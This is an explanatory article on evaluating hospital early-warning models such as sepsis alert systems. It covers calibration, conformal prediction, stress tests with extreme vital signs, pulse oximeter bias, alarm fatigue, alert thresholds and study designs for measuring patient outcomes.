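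*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested 14 models on 55 dataset configurations and reported less favourable results. The worst model's 80% intervals contained only 40% of outcomes. Results were closer to those of Adler and colleagues for the models most similar to the ones they tested, which had average coverage gaps of about 5 to 7 points when all forecast steps were pooled. But pooling hid larger errors. In one traffic dataset, errors reached 38 points at particular times of day, but coverage was too high at some hours and too low at others, so the pooled gap was under 1 point.

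The 2026 study also tried to correct the models with data from earlier forecasts. In one case, the correction raised the coverage of 90% intervals from 77% to 91%. Across all models, it reduced the pooled gap by 37% but the gap measured separately at each forecast step by only 19%. The health series named in the study cover hospital patient counts, Covid deaths and American births, not measurements from individual patients. A hospital would therefore need to test coverage on its own patients' vital signs, separately for each forecast step and for high and low predicted values.

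### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction builds prediction intervals from a model's past errors. It works with any model and doesn't require the errors to follow a bell curve. In this invented example, a team wants 80% intervals for mean arterial pressure (MAP) one hour ahead.

1. The team runs the finished model on nine patients who were not in its training data, making one forecast for each.
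2. It records the size of each error and sorts them: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 11 and 15 mmHg.
3. It multiplies 80% by the number of past patients plus one, which gives 0.8 × 10 = 8, and takes the eighth error, 11 mmHg.
4. For a new patient with a forecast of 74 mmHg, it reports 74 ± 11, or 63 to 85 mmHg.

This works because the new patient's error is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest among the ten errors. In eight of those ten ranks it is no larger than 11, so the interval has an 80% chance of containing the reading.

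The argument assumes that past and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probability of seeing those data. This assumption can fail when a patient's condition changes. If the nine errors came from stable patients and the new patient starts to bleed, her error is likely to be close to the largest of the nine or above it. The assumption can also fail at a new hospital. If different monitors and drugs doubled every error there, only five of the nine would still be within 11 mmHg, and coverage would fall to a little over half.

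The passage of time alone can weaken the assumption that new errors will resemble past ones. The 2026 study of pretrained models used a correction that relies on this assumption, though it is not conformal prediction. The correction reduced the pooled gap by 67% when its data were drawn at random from the whole period, but by 37% when it used only the earliest data. Hospitals don't have data from the future, so 37% is the relevant figure.

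Even when the assumption holds, the 80% coverage is an average over patients. If coverage is 85% for the nine in ten patients who stay stable and 35% for those who deteriorate, overall coverage is still 80%. A team should therefore report coverage separately for patients who later became hypotensive.

For yes-or-no outcomes, conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers instead of a range. *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor to Predict Sepsis Mortality* describes a model that can list survival, death or both for a patient with sepsis. If it lists both, it has too little information to choose between them and flags the patient for a clinician to review.

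### How COMPOSER declines to give a score

COMPOSER uses a conformal test to decide whether to score a patient at all. Shashikumar and colleagues built two reference sets from the training data, one of septic records and one of non-septic records. Each hour, the model compresses a patient's measurements into a short list of numbers and measures how similar that list is to the records in each set. It then calculates

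p = share of reference records at least as unusual as the new one.

The model returns "indeterminate" and gives no risk score if p, the share of records as unusual as the new patient's, is 0.05 or less in both the septic and non-septic sets. Suppose each set has 200 records. If six septic records and four non-septic ones are as unusual as the new patient's, p is 0.03 for the septic set and 0.02 for the non-septic set, so the result is indeterminate. If 40 non-septic records were as unusual, p would be 0.20 for that set and the model would give a risk score.

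The researchers trained COMPOSER at one American health system and tested it there and at another. Of more than 6 million hourly records, it rejected about 20% of the non-septic ones and 8% of the septic ones. Its cut-off of 0.05 would be expected to reject at most 5% if the reference records had been chosen at random, but Shashikumar and colleagues selected them according to how much data was missing and how well the model predicted them. As a result, ordinary records from patients with a lot of missing data can look unusual. The cut-off is therefore a tunable setting that does not guarantee a particular rejection rate.

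In the median test group, the model rejected every record from the period before sepsis for only 1.1% of septic patients. However, the hourly records in the accuracy table add up to about 4.9 million, so the reported specificity and PPV probably leave out the rejected hours. A hospital should count these hours too, since patients without a score still need care.

In the second system's intensive care units, COMPOSER produced 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, against 0.296 for a plain neural network with the same inputs. Not all of that 85% reduction came from rejecting records, because COMPOSER also handles old measurements differently. The paper also reports a specificity of 67% and a PPV of 23% for the plain network, which are hard to reconcile. With sepsis in 2.9% of hours, that specificity cannot produce a PPV above about 8%.

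Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how staff should respond differently to an indeterminate result than to a low score. They suggest separating patients with many missing results, who may need blood tests, from those whose measurements are complete but unfamiliar. The distinction matters because a low score based on missing data can falsely reassure a nurse. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes COMPOSER's introduction in two San Diego emergency departments, which was associated with lower mortality from sepsis. A later version, described in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, uses a language model to assess patients with uncertain scores, considering 19 possible diagnoses such as heart failure and a clot in the lung.

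### Testing with extreme vital signs

Ordinary test data contain few patients with extremely abnormal measurements, so a model can have a good AUROC and still fail on these patients. Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health*. They trained models to predict death in hospital from 48 hours of intensive care data, using 21,139 stays from one American dataset and 30,681 from another. They then made 177,507 artificial cases by taking the records of a handful of real survivors with healthy measurements and moving one or more vital signs into a dangerous range.

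The main comparison was between logistic regression and two recurrent networks, one of which processes each vital sign separately before combining them. A case counted as recognised if its predicted risk passed the model's alert threshold.

| Cases recognised | Logistic regression | Standard recurrent network | Network with separate channels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One dangerous vital sign | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |
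| Several dangerous vital signs | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |
| Vital signs worsening over 48 hours | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

Overall, the models missed 66% of the dangerous conditions. Both recurrent networks failed to respond to abnormally slow breathing. A transformer responded better to several vital signs, but also missed slow breathing and high temperatures. Training the standard network with extra examples of patients who died, or weighting those examples more heavily, did not solve the problem.

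The logistic regression failed because it multiplies each input by a fixed weight, so its predicted risk can only rise or only fall as that input increases. If low blood pressure raises the predicted risk, high blood pressure must lower it. When the researchers raised six vital signs to dangerously high levels at once, the predicted risk fell in every case.

The 66% is not an estimate of how many real patients such models would miss. Pias and colleagues labelled every case with a sustained dangerous vital sign as a death, but many real patients with one survive because staff treat them, so a well-calibrated model might give some of these cases a risk below the alert threshold. Two doctors reviewed only 18 of the cases, and the researchers labelled the rest from published ranges. Some cases are implausible, such as a patient who breathes far too slowly for two days while every other measurement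 stays normal, and a parallel test of breast cancer models included tumour sizes up to 986 mm.

Whether predicted risk rises or falls as vital signs worsen is stronger evidence, because it does not depend on those labels. Predicted risk should not fall as six vital signs become dangerous, and we can judge this without knowing whether the patient would die. Models learn from treated patients, and their training data contain few extreme values, so good results on ordinary patients do not rule out this fault.

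A hospital can run a similar test in a few days. The team takes the records of about 50 stable patients and changes one vital sign in small steps, from normal to dangerously low and from normal to dangerously high, keeping related values such as systolic and mean arterial pressure consistent. It then plots the predicted risk and asks clinicians to mark any stretch where the risk stays flat or falls when it should rise. The test should also include combinations, such as fast breathing with low blood pressure. If the model fails, the hospital can keep a NEWS2 alert running alongside it, because NEWS2 adds points for dangerous values at both extremes.

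Patients with unusual inputs are not protected enough by a model that abstains. A test like COMPOSER's might return "indeterminate" for very unusual vital signs, but they may be unusual because the patient is close to death. If the result is indeterminate and a measurement is dangerous, someone should check on the patient in person.

### Missing values

Repeating the last value makes a patient look stable, and it only works if there is an earlier value. When there was none, Pias and colleagues gave their neural networks a normal value. A rule like this makes a patient whose lactate nobody has measured look like one with a normal result.

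COMPOSER reduces the influence of old values so that they are not treated as new. It multiplies each measurement's distance from the average by a weight that starts at 1 and falls as the measurement gets older. Training starts with a setting that gives a weight of 0.54 after 24 hours, then adjusts that setting for each measurement. However, this method also moves a very abnormal result towards the average when nobody repeats the test.

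A team can measure the effect of gaps by taking past patients with complete records whom the model correctly flagged, deleting some of their data and running the model again. If the model flagged 200 septic patients with complete data but only 150 after the team deleted the last six hours of vital signs, it lost a quarter of its correct alerts because of the gap. The deletions should copy gaps that happen in practice, such as a night without observations or a laboratory system that stops sending results. Deleting values at random makes the test too easy, because the neighbouring readings usually remain.

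The test shows the effect of losing information, but not why it was missing. Staff take more measurements when they are worried about a patient, so the team should also compare calibration between patients with many recent measurements and those with few.

### Faulty measurements

A sensor that falls off may record a pulse of zero, and a nurse may type a temperature of 73 °C instead of 37. Simple limits can catch these errors, and COMPOSER's conformal test can reject some that they miss. A believable wrong value is harder to detect. For example, if the pressure sensor for an arterial line sits 10 cm too low, it adds about 7 mmHg to every reading. A patient with a mean arterial pressure of 62 mmHg then appears to have one of 69, which is above the usual limit for hypotension and which an outlier test is unlikely to reject.

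Such errors can also harm calibration when a hospital uses a model developed elsewhere. Van Calster and colleagues point out that if one hospital's measurements are consistently higher than another's, the predicted risks will be wrong even if the patients are the same.

A team can test how the software handles faulty data by adding faults to clean records. It can freeze a value for an hour, add a brief spike, shift every blood pressure by 7 mmHg or enter a laboratory result in the wrong unit. For each fault, the team records whether the software rejects the value and, if not, how many alerts appear or disappear. Detecting small shifts requires a second measurement, such as an arm cuff reading to compare with the arterial line. The team should run at least some of these tests through the hospital's live data connection with a dummy patient, because the software that transfers the data may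 change or drop values before the model receives them.

### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen from how much light passes through a finger. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and many oximeters overestimate oxygen in patients with darker skin. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared oximeter readings with arterial blood tests. When the oximeter showed an oxygen saturation of 92% to 96%, the blood test showed less than 88% in 11.7% of paired readings from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients.

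An oximeter error of a few percentage points can change a patient's care. The woman on the surgical ward had an oxygen saturation of 95% at 13:00 and a NEWS2 total of 6. If the oximeter read three percentage points too high, her true saturation was 92%, which scores 2 points instead of 1. Her total should have been 7, the threshold for continuous monitoring.

The same error can enter the label. The lung component of the SOFA score uses oxygen measured in an arterial blood test, but software often substitutes the oximeter reading when there is no blood test. A patient with falsely high readings may then never meet the criteria for organ dysfunction. The model predicts a low risk for her, she is labeled a non-case, and a calibration plot for Black patients looks fine because the prediction and the label share the same error.

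A team can check whether oximeter errors affect a model's alerts differently across skin tones by using pairs of oximeter readings and arterial blood tests taken within ten minutes of each other. For each skin-tone group, the team calculates the average difference between the two measurements and the share of patients whose low oxygen the oximeter missed. It then runs the model twice for each pair, once with each oxygen value, and counts the alerts that change. Many hospitals record ethnicity but not skin tone, and ethnicity is a poor substitute because skin tone varies widely within every ethnic group. Arterial tests also come mostly from very ill patients, so the results may not apply to an ordinary ward. Subtracting a fixed amount from every Black patient's reading would not solve the problem, because the error varies from one reading to the next. If the team finds a difference between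 groups, staff can confirm borderline readings with a blood test, and the hospital can look for oximeters that perform better on darker skin.

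## Choosing alert thresholds and limiting alarm fatigue

Once a hospital trusts a model's risk estimates, it must decide which ones should interrupt a nurse or doctor. Bedside monitors pose the same problem. They sound an alarm when a measurement such as heart rate crosses a limit, and staff who hear many false or unhelpful alarms may respond slowly or not at all, which clinicians call alarm fatigue. Studies of these alarms give some idea of how frequent model alerts might affect staff, although alarms and alerts differ in important ways.

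### How often monitors sound

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm for 461 patients in five intensive care units in San Francisco over 31 days. The monitors sounded 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Nurse scientists reviewed 12,671 of the alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. Even among the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat.

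In *Alarm Management in Provisional COVID-19 Intensive Care Units*, Wunderlich, Frey and colleagues (2024) found about 122 alarms per bed per day in two ordinary intensive care units in Berlin and 151 in two temporary COVID-19 units. These figures exclude ventilator alarms, which the system did not store correctly.

An accurate alarm does not always require action. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 40 patients at a children's hospital and counted an alarm as actionable if it led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or should have. In intensive care, 87% of alarms needed no action, as did 99% on an ordinary ward. Of the heart rate alarms in intensive care, 95% were accurate but only 1% were actionable, so better sensors would have removed very few of them.

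Other estimates are similar. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, said in a 2013 safety alert that 85% to 99% of alarms were clinically insignificant, according to *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*. The review *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* gives a range of 72% to 99% for earlier studies and up to 94% in more recent summaries.

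### What researchers have measured in staff

Safety bodies treat alarm fatigue as a cause of deaths, mainly because of individual incidents. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 after several low heart rate alarms that nobody on the unit remembered hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. Such cases show that staff can miss critical alarms, but they don't show how often this happens or how many deaths would be prevented if there were fewer alarms.

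Bonafide and colleagues measured how quickly nurses responded to 647 potentially serious alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. Nurses responded more slowly when that patient had had more non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours. The study was too small to adjust for workload, and a nurse with a difficult shift may have both more alarms and less time to answer them. A nurse may also have learned, correctly, that a particular child's monitor sounds whenever the child moves.

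A larger study from the same group supports that second explanation. In 551 hours of video of 100 patients, nurses answered actionable alarms in under a minute on average, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* The hospital reports an average of seven minutes for all alarms, while AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017) reports a mean of more than ten. The nurses seem to have been good at guessing which alarms mattered. But fewer than 1% of alarms were actionable, so the under-a-minute average is based on a small share of the data.

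In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from two months in three Swedish emergency departments. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. The paper's estimates imply that 100 extra alarms an hour would add less than one second to the high-severity median and about 21 seconds to the low-severity one. That is a small effect, at least for high-severity alarms. But staff confirmed alarms by pressing a button on the monitor, which does not show that anyone assessed the patient, and the researchers could not tell which alarms were true.

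Staff also report that alarms harm them. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites research in which 75% to 79% of intensive care nurses had stress and sleep problems related to alarms. In Berlin, staff in the COVID-19 units reported more alarm fatigue than those in the ordinary units. The extra alarms may not be the main reason, because the COVID-19 staff also had less intensive care experience and saw many patients die.

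There is good evidence that most alarms need no action, and fairly good evidence that nurses respond more slowly to patients whose monitors sound often. The evidence is weaker on whether they do so because of fatigue or sensible judgement, and the size of the harm to patients is unknown.

### From alarms to alerts

Bonafide and colleagues cite psychology experiments in which people quickly learned to ignore unreliable alarms or respond to them more slowly. People probably learn to treat model alerts the same way, but they receive far fewer of them. The most exposed nurses in the filmed study had heard at least 80 non-actionable alarms from one patient in two hours, whereas a ward nurse might get a few sepsis alerts in a shift.

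However, each false alert can take longer to deal with. About 86% of the Swedish alarms had technical causes, such as a loose electrode, which a nurse can often deal with at a glance. Checking a false sepsis alert may take ten minutes, because it can involve reading notes and examining a patient who does look unwell. Staff time is therefore likely to be a bigger problem than noise, and a hospital can estimate the time needed before switching the alerts on.

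### The arithmetic of repeated scoring

Suppose a hospital has 400 patients and a model scores each one every 15 minutes, producing 38,400 scores a day. Suppose also that 0.25% of the scores are followed by sepsis within four hours, and that the model has a sensitivity of 25% and a specificity of 96%.

| | Sepsis within 4 hours | No sepsis within 4 hours | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| High score | 24 | 1,532 | 1,556 |
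| Low score | 72 | 36,772 | 36,844 |
| Total | 96 | 38,304 | 38,400 |

Only 24 of the 1,556 high scores are correct, a PPV of about 1.5%. Staff who checked every high score would make 65 checks to find each correct one. At five minutes a check, this would take about 130 hours a day. Specificity would have to rise from 96% to 99.75%, with the same sensitivity, for one high score in five to be correct.

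These numbers are close to real ones. With a four-hour horizon, Wong and colleagues found that the second Epic model required 24 evaluations per correct alert at Emory, 43 at MetroHealth, 60 in Oregon and 69 at Michigan. Sensitivity and specificity at Michigan were the same as in the example. When an alert counted as correct if sepsis occurred at any later point in the stay, as it might for a watchlist, the model required 4 to 8 evaluations per correct alert.

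High scores also cluster in the same patients. Each patient who develops sepsis has 16 scores in the preceding four hours, so the 96 scores in the first column could come from six people. Sixteen patients with falsely high scores all day would produce 1,536 false high scores, slightly more than the total in the table. The number of messages therefore depends heavily on how the hospital handles repeated high scores from the same patient.

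### Choosing a threshold

A threshold should depend on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alert. If doctors consider one miss as bad as 19 false alerts, an alert is worthwhile when the patient's risk is above 1 in 20, or 5%. In general,

threshold risk t = cost of a false alert / (cost of a false alert + cost of a miss).

For each missed case, a team choosing a threshold should count only the harm that an alert could have prevented. If a doctor was about to give antibiotics anyway, the patient loses nothing when the model doesn't alert. For each false alert, the team should count staff time, unnecessary tests or drugs, and any delay in responding to later alerts. None of these is easy to measure, so the team should check whether its choice of threshold changes across a range of plausible values.

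Net benefit, which the Danish researchers used to compare models, can also compare thresholds for one model. It is the number of true alerts minus a penalty for false ones, and the penalty grows with t. The table shows net benefit per 1,000 patients, 20 of whom develop sepsis. Its figures are invented, and the middle row has the same alerts as the 1,000-patient table at the start.

| Score cut-off | True alerts | False alerts | Net benefit if t = 2% | If t = 5% | If t = 20% |
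|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 16 | 200 | 11.9 | 5.5 | −34.0 |
| Middle | 12 | 49 | 11.0 | 9.4 | −0.3 |
| High | 8 | 16 | 7.7 | 7.2 | 4.0 |

When t is 2%, one miss is as bad as 49 false alerts, and the low cut-off is best. At 5%, the middle cut-off is best. At 20%, one miss is as bad as four false alerts, and the low and middle cut-offs are both worse than having no alerts, which would give a net benefit of zero.

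Choosing a cut-off by net benefit does not limit how much work the alerts create. Suppose these 1,000 patients pass through the hospital in a week and each alert takes a nurse 15 minutes. The high cut-off then needs 6 hours a week, the middle one about 15 and the low one 54. Moving from high to middle finds four more cases for about nine extra hours, and moving from middle to low finds another four for about 39. A hospital with only ten hours to spare would have to use the high cut-off or find more staff. If it chose the middle one without adding staff, some alerts would have to wait, and nurses might respond to the true ones too late.

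A team that wants alerts at a 5% risk cannot simply set the threshold at a score of 5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out that Epic's score, for example, is not a probability. The hospital has to count true and false alerts at several cut-offs in its own silent test, after applying any rules about repeat alerts, because those rules change both counts.

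### Waiting before an alert

A persistence rule sends an alert only if the score stays high for a set time. It works well for screening out brief disturbances, such as a patient moving or a sensor slipping. Such a rule accounted for most of the apparent advantage of the Hypotension Prediction Index over an ordinary blood pressure alarm.

Requiring several high scores in a row delays alerts, which matters more when a model updates slowly. If a sepsis model runs every 15 minutes and the rule requires four high scores in a row, each alert comes 45 minutes later. At Emory, where the median lead time was 1.9 hours, that would shorten the typical warning by about 40%. For the woman on the surgical ward, whose invented scores came every three hours, a rule requiring two high scores in a row would have prevented the false alert at 03:00. It would also have delayed the true alert from 15:00 to at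 least 18:00, when she already met the sepsis criteria.

Requiring a score to stay high before an alert sounds also does little to reduce false alarms from patients whose scores are high all day. If the 1,532 false high scores came mostly from 16 very ill people, nearly all of those scores would meet that requirement.

### Silencing repeated alerts

Silencing suppresses further alerts about a patient for a set time after an alert. In the most clustered version of the example, with an eight-hour silence, each of the 16 patients with constantly high scores would cause three false alerts a day, or 48 in total. If the 24 true high scores came from two patients, each with 12 in a row, they would cause two true alerts. The hospital would have 50 alerts a day instead of 1,556, but only 4% would be correct. Four of the six patients who developed sepsis would still have no alert in the four hours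 before it.

Wong and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. When they simulated silencing repeat alerts for eight hours at all four health systems, the number of alerts fell substantially, but PPV remained low. Silencing removes both correct and false repeats, so it saves time without making the model better at distinguishing high-risk from low-risk patients.

Silencing further alerts after one fires can also block a useful alert. When the Tufts researchers simulated an eight-hour silence for the same Epic model, the prediction-level AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They attribute the drop to "informative suppression". Patients who eventually develop sepsis often have early false alerts, which block alerts closer to onset.

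At Tufts, 13.6% of predictions in the first two hours of a stay reached the alert threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later. Sepsis began within the first 12 hours in 72% of cases, so an alert soon after arrival could prevent further alerts for much of the period when sepsis was most likely. Wong and colleagues also found that alerts were most frequent just after admission.

An AUROC of 0.53 may exaggerate the clinical loss from silencing alerts, because staff have already had one alert about each affected patient. If that alert led staff to watch the patient more closely, the silence that followed may have done no harm, but an hour-by-hour analysis doesn't count this benefit during the silent hours. If a nurse instead examined the patient, found nothing and moved on, the next eight hours without an alert could be falsely reassuring.

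The two studies measured different things and do not contradict each other, since silencing alerts can cut the workload and still hide important changes. A hospital could reduce that risk by shortening the silence in the first hours of a stay, or by allowing a new alert if the score rises well above its level at the first alert. Neither study reports trying either change, so the hospital would need to test it on its own records. Staff should also be able to see that a patient's alerts are off. Drew and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration and a medical devices association have warned of deaths after staff silenced monitor alarms.

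### Who gets the alert

A hospital can use more than one threshold by sorting alerts into tiers. In the net benefit example, the 24 alerts at the high cut-off could go to a nurse's phone, while the 37 that reach only the middle cut-off could add patients to a list that someone reviews every few hours. About one in three phone alerts would be correct, compared with about one in nine on the list. The drawback is that the four septic patients on the list would wait longer to be seen.

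The Swedish results suggest that staff can keep responding quickly to top-tier alarms even when there are many lesser ones. Part of the difference in response came from the equipment, though, because staff had to confirm high-severity alarms at the bedside to stop them, while lesser alarms stopped on their own if the measurement returned to normal. Tiers also fail if too many alerts reach the top tier.

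Each alert needs a named recipient. Nearly all the staff Johansson and colleagues interviewed thought the whole team shared responsibility for alarms, and one doctor described co-workers ignoring alarms because they assumed someone else would respond. The message should also include the reason for the alert. On the ward that Bonafide and colleagues filmed, nurses' phones showed only a room number and the word "monitor", so a nurse could not tell a loose sensor from a dangerous heart rhythm without going to look.

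Wong and colleagues suggest that a bedside nurse or a team meeting could screen alerts before a doctor acts on them. A nurse who monitors several wards remotely can also do this, and can compare patients across the hospital without leaving other patients unattended. But this adds a handover, and the remote nurse cannot see that a patient looks grey or has just walked back from the bathroom. In the Philadelphia study, nurses responded faster if they had already answered an alarm for the same patient, possibly because they knew things about the patient that a remote nurse would not. The hospital should therefore measure the time from the first high score until someone reaches the bedside, not until the remote nurse opens the message.

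### A model built for fewer false alerts

These rules manage false alerts but don't stop the model from producing them. In *Vital Signs—Only Machine Learning Model for Acute Inpatient Deterioration*, Romero-Brufau, Smunyahirun and colleagues (2025) tried to build a model with a high positive predictive value from the start. It uses four vital signs, age and sex to predict whether a Mayo Clinic patient will need a rapid response team or an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. Its boosted trees compare the past hour with readings from more than 24 hours earlier, so they can pick up changes from the patient's own baseline. After each alert, the system sends no more alerts about that patient for 24 hours.

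In training, the researchers weighted a missed deterioration ten times as heavily as a false alert. They had first used a factor of eight, the approximate ratio of stays without deterioration to stays with it, but switched to ten because it gave better results. They chose the factor by tuning the model rather than by estimating harm to patients, although they say it reflects clinical priorities.

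In the test data, the model had a sensitivity of 73% and a positive predictive value (PPV) of 30%, and produced 0.17 alerts per patient per day. A hospital with 400 similar patients would have 68 alerts a day, about 21 of them correct. At the same sensitivity, Epic's Deterioration Index had a PPV of 8%. Results varied widely between Mayo's sites.

| Site | Stays with deterioration | AUROC | PPV |
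|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rochester | 12.7% | 0.92 | 55% |
| Arizona | 16.6% | 0.86 | 32% |
| Mayo Clinic Health System | 6.8% | 0.79 | 13% |
| Florida | 5.5% | 0.83 | 9% |

The paper's conclusion emphasises the PPV of 55% at Rochester, but in Florida there would be about ten false alerts for every true one. Differences in how often patients deteriorate explain only part of the gap, because patients deteriorated more often in Arizona than in Rochester, yet the PPV there was much lower. The training data also included patients from all the sites, so the model might perform worse at a hospital outside Mayo.

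The test patients were also unusual. The researchers removed any stay with a gap of more than six hours between measurements, and only about a sixth of the original stays remained after all their quality checks. They note that patients with long gaps are probably more stable. Leaving those patients out would raise the share who deteriorate, and therefore the PPV.

The model also uses the time between measurements, which Romero-Brufau and colleagues describe as an indirect sign of a nurse's worry. Almost all the events were rapid response calls, which staff decide to make. Some correct alerts may therefore have been for patients nurses were already watching closely. The researchers have not yet tested the model in live care, and their results do not show how many alerts came before anyone was concerned.

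### Telling staff what to do

An alert that gives only a risk leaves the recipient to work out the cause and the treatment. In *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards*, Pulick, Carey and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the treatment as well. They started with 3,995 hospital stays in which eCART, the machine learning score that outperformed NEWS in an American comparison, had flagged a ward patient as high risk. Doctors and other trained reviewers read the charts and found that the patient had deteriorated in 2,480 of the stays (62%). For each of these, they recorded which treatments had been, or would have been, lifesaving.

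The models then used measurements available at the time of the high score to predict the need for each of ten treatments. The researchers trained them on 1,858 patients from three health systems and tested them on 622 from a fourth. They left earlier treatments out of the inputs so that the predictions could not simply repeat what doctors had already started. The table gives results for five treatments, with AUROC averaged across model types.

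| Treatment | Patients who needed it | Had it in the previous 48 hours | AUROC, all patients | AUROC, untreated patients |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Antimicrobials | 300 | 67% | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Rapid fluids | 231 | 39% | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Transfusion | 60 | 30% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Drugs to support circulation | 49 | 8% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Anticoagulants | 36 | 64% | 0.66 | 0.59 |

A recommendation helps most when the patient has not had the treatment and the model can predict the need for it. Transfusion meets both conditions, although only 60 test patients needed one. Nearly all patients were untreated with drugs that support the circulation, but the models predicted the need for these drugs poorly. Two thirds of patients had already received some antimicrobials, so recommending them would often repeat a doctor's decision.

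The test also left out the 38% of flagged patients who had not deteriorated. In practice, these patients would also get recommendations, and a false alert that recommends a drug could do more harm than one that only prompts a nurse to check the patient. The reviewers' labels are better than a list of what doctors ordered, but they rely on hindsight and do not prove that a treatment would have saved the patient.

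A hospital can tie an alert to an action even if the model doesn't predict which treatment the patient needs. After a sepsis alert, for example, a named nurse could examine the patient within 30 minutes, repeat the vital signs and call a doctor if there are signs of infection. A false alert would then lead to an extra examination rather than unnecessary antibiotics. The hospital can count how often the examination happens on time and how often it changes the patient's care. If it rarely changes care, the hospital can raise the threshold or drop the alert.

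## Testing whether warnings improve patients' outcomes

To learn whether alerts help more patients survive, a hospital has to compare patients whose staff received alerts with similar patients whose staff did not. Counting how often alerts lead to prompt examinations does not show this, and a model's accuracy is a poor guide to it. For example, the Hypotension Prediction Index predicts low blood pressure well, but patients in its largest trial had about as many complications with it as without it.

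### From a correct alert to a life saved

An alert helps a patient only if someone sees it, believes it and acts sooner because of it, and if acting sooner improves the patient's chances. In the table of 1,000 patients, the model flagged 12 of the 20 who developed sepsis. Suppose doctors were already treating six of the 12, and that of the other six, staff open the alert for five, believe it for four and give antibiotics two hours sooner to three. If each hour of delay raises mortality by 4%, and one in ten of these patients would otherwise die, treating them two hours sooner lowers each patient's risk of death by about 0.8 percentage points. For three patients, that is 0.024 deaths prevented, or about one for every 42,000 patients the model scores.

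A more accurate model might not improve on this. If it flagged 15 septic patients instead of 12, but doctors were already treating the extra three, no more patients would survive. If staff instead reached all six untreated patients in time, the benefit would double with the same model.

Staff respond to alerts from some systems far more often than from others. The 2026 commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of 31,591 alerts from TREWS, a sepsis model from Johns Hopkins University, and did so within three hours for 73%. In the two San Diego emergency departments that used COMPOSER, the model that can decline to give a score, nurses closed only 5.9% of alerts without responding.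 As with the Swedish alarms, a response on screen does not prove that anyone examined the patient.

### What each study design can rule out

| Design | What is compared | Main explanation ruled out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after | The same wards before and after launch | Lasting differences between hospitals | Anything else that changed over time |
| Matched comparison | Similar patients with and without an alert or response | Differences in the recorded data | Differences nobody recorded |
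| Stepped-wedge trial | Wards that start using alerts on random dates | Lasting differences between wards | Depends on a correct adjustment for time |
| Randomised by patient | Patients on the same wards | Differences between patients, apart from chance | Staff may treat both groups differently after seeing alerts |
| Randomised by ward | Wards with and without alerts | Time trends | Few wards, and patients move between them |

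Most hospitals use the before-and-after design because they can switch a model on everywhere at once. Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system*, warn that other events during the study can distort the result. Tarabichi (2021), in *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration*, adds that staff may work differently because they know someone is watching. The recorded death rate among patients diagnosed with sepsis also tends to fall over the years, perhaps partly because hospitals diagnose more mild cases.

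An alert can make sepsis mortality appear to fall by increasing the number of patients counted as having sepsis. Suppose that before a hospital introduces an alert, 20 of 100 sepsis patients die. Afterwards, alerts prompt clinicians to order cultures and antibiotics for 25 additional patients with mild illness, who then meet the definition of sepsis and all survive. Mortality falls from 20% to 16%, although the number of deaths is still 20. Counting deaths among all patients who came to the hospital, with or without sepsis, avoids this error.

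Some studies fall between these designs. In a study of 2,740 patients, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York sent alerts to staff on some units and suppressed them on others, without randomising (Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives*). This controls for time trends but not for differences between the units. In *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*, Leisman, Deng and colleagues switched alerts on and off every seven days, so the patients treated with and without alerts came from the same departments and seasons.

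Randomised trials are rare partly because they have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sepsis mortality from 10% to 9%, a trial randomised by patient needs about 27,000 patients with sepsis. Randomising by ward requires even more, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. Smaller trials therefore often measure how quickly patients get antibiotics. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only three of its 11 studies went beyond accuracy to measure how alerts affected care or patients.

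### TREWS and the patients whose alerts doctors confirmed

The TREWS study covered 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the others, a relative reduction of 18.7% (9.4% to 27.0%).

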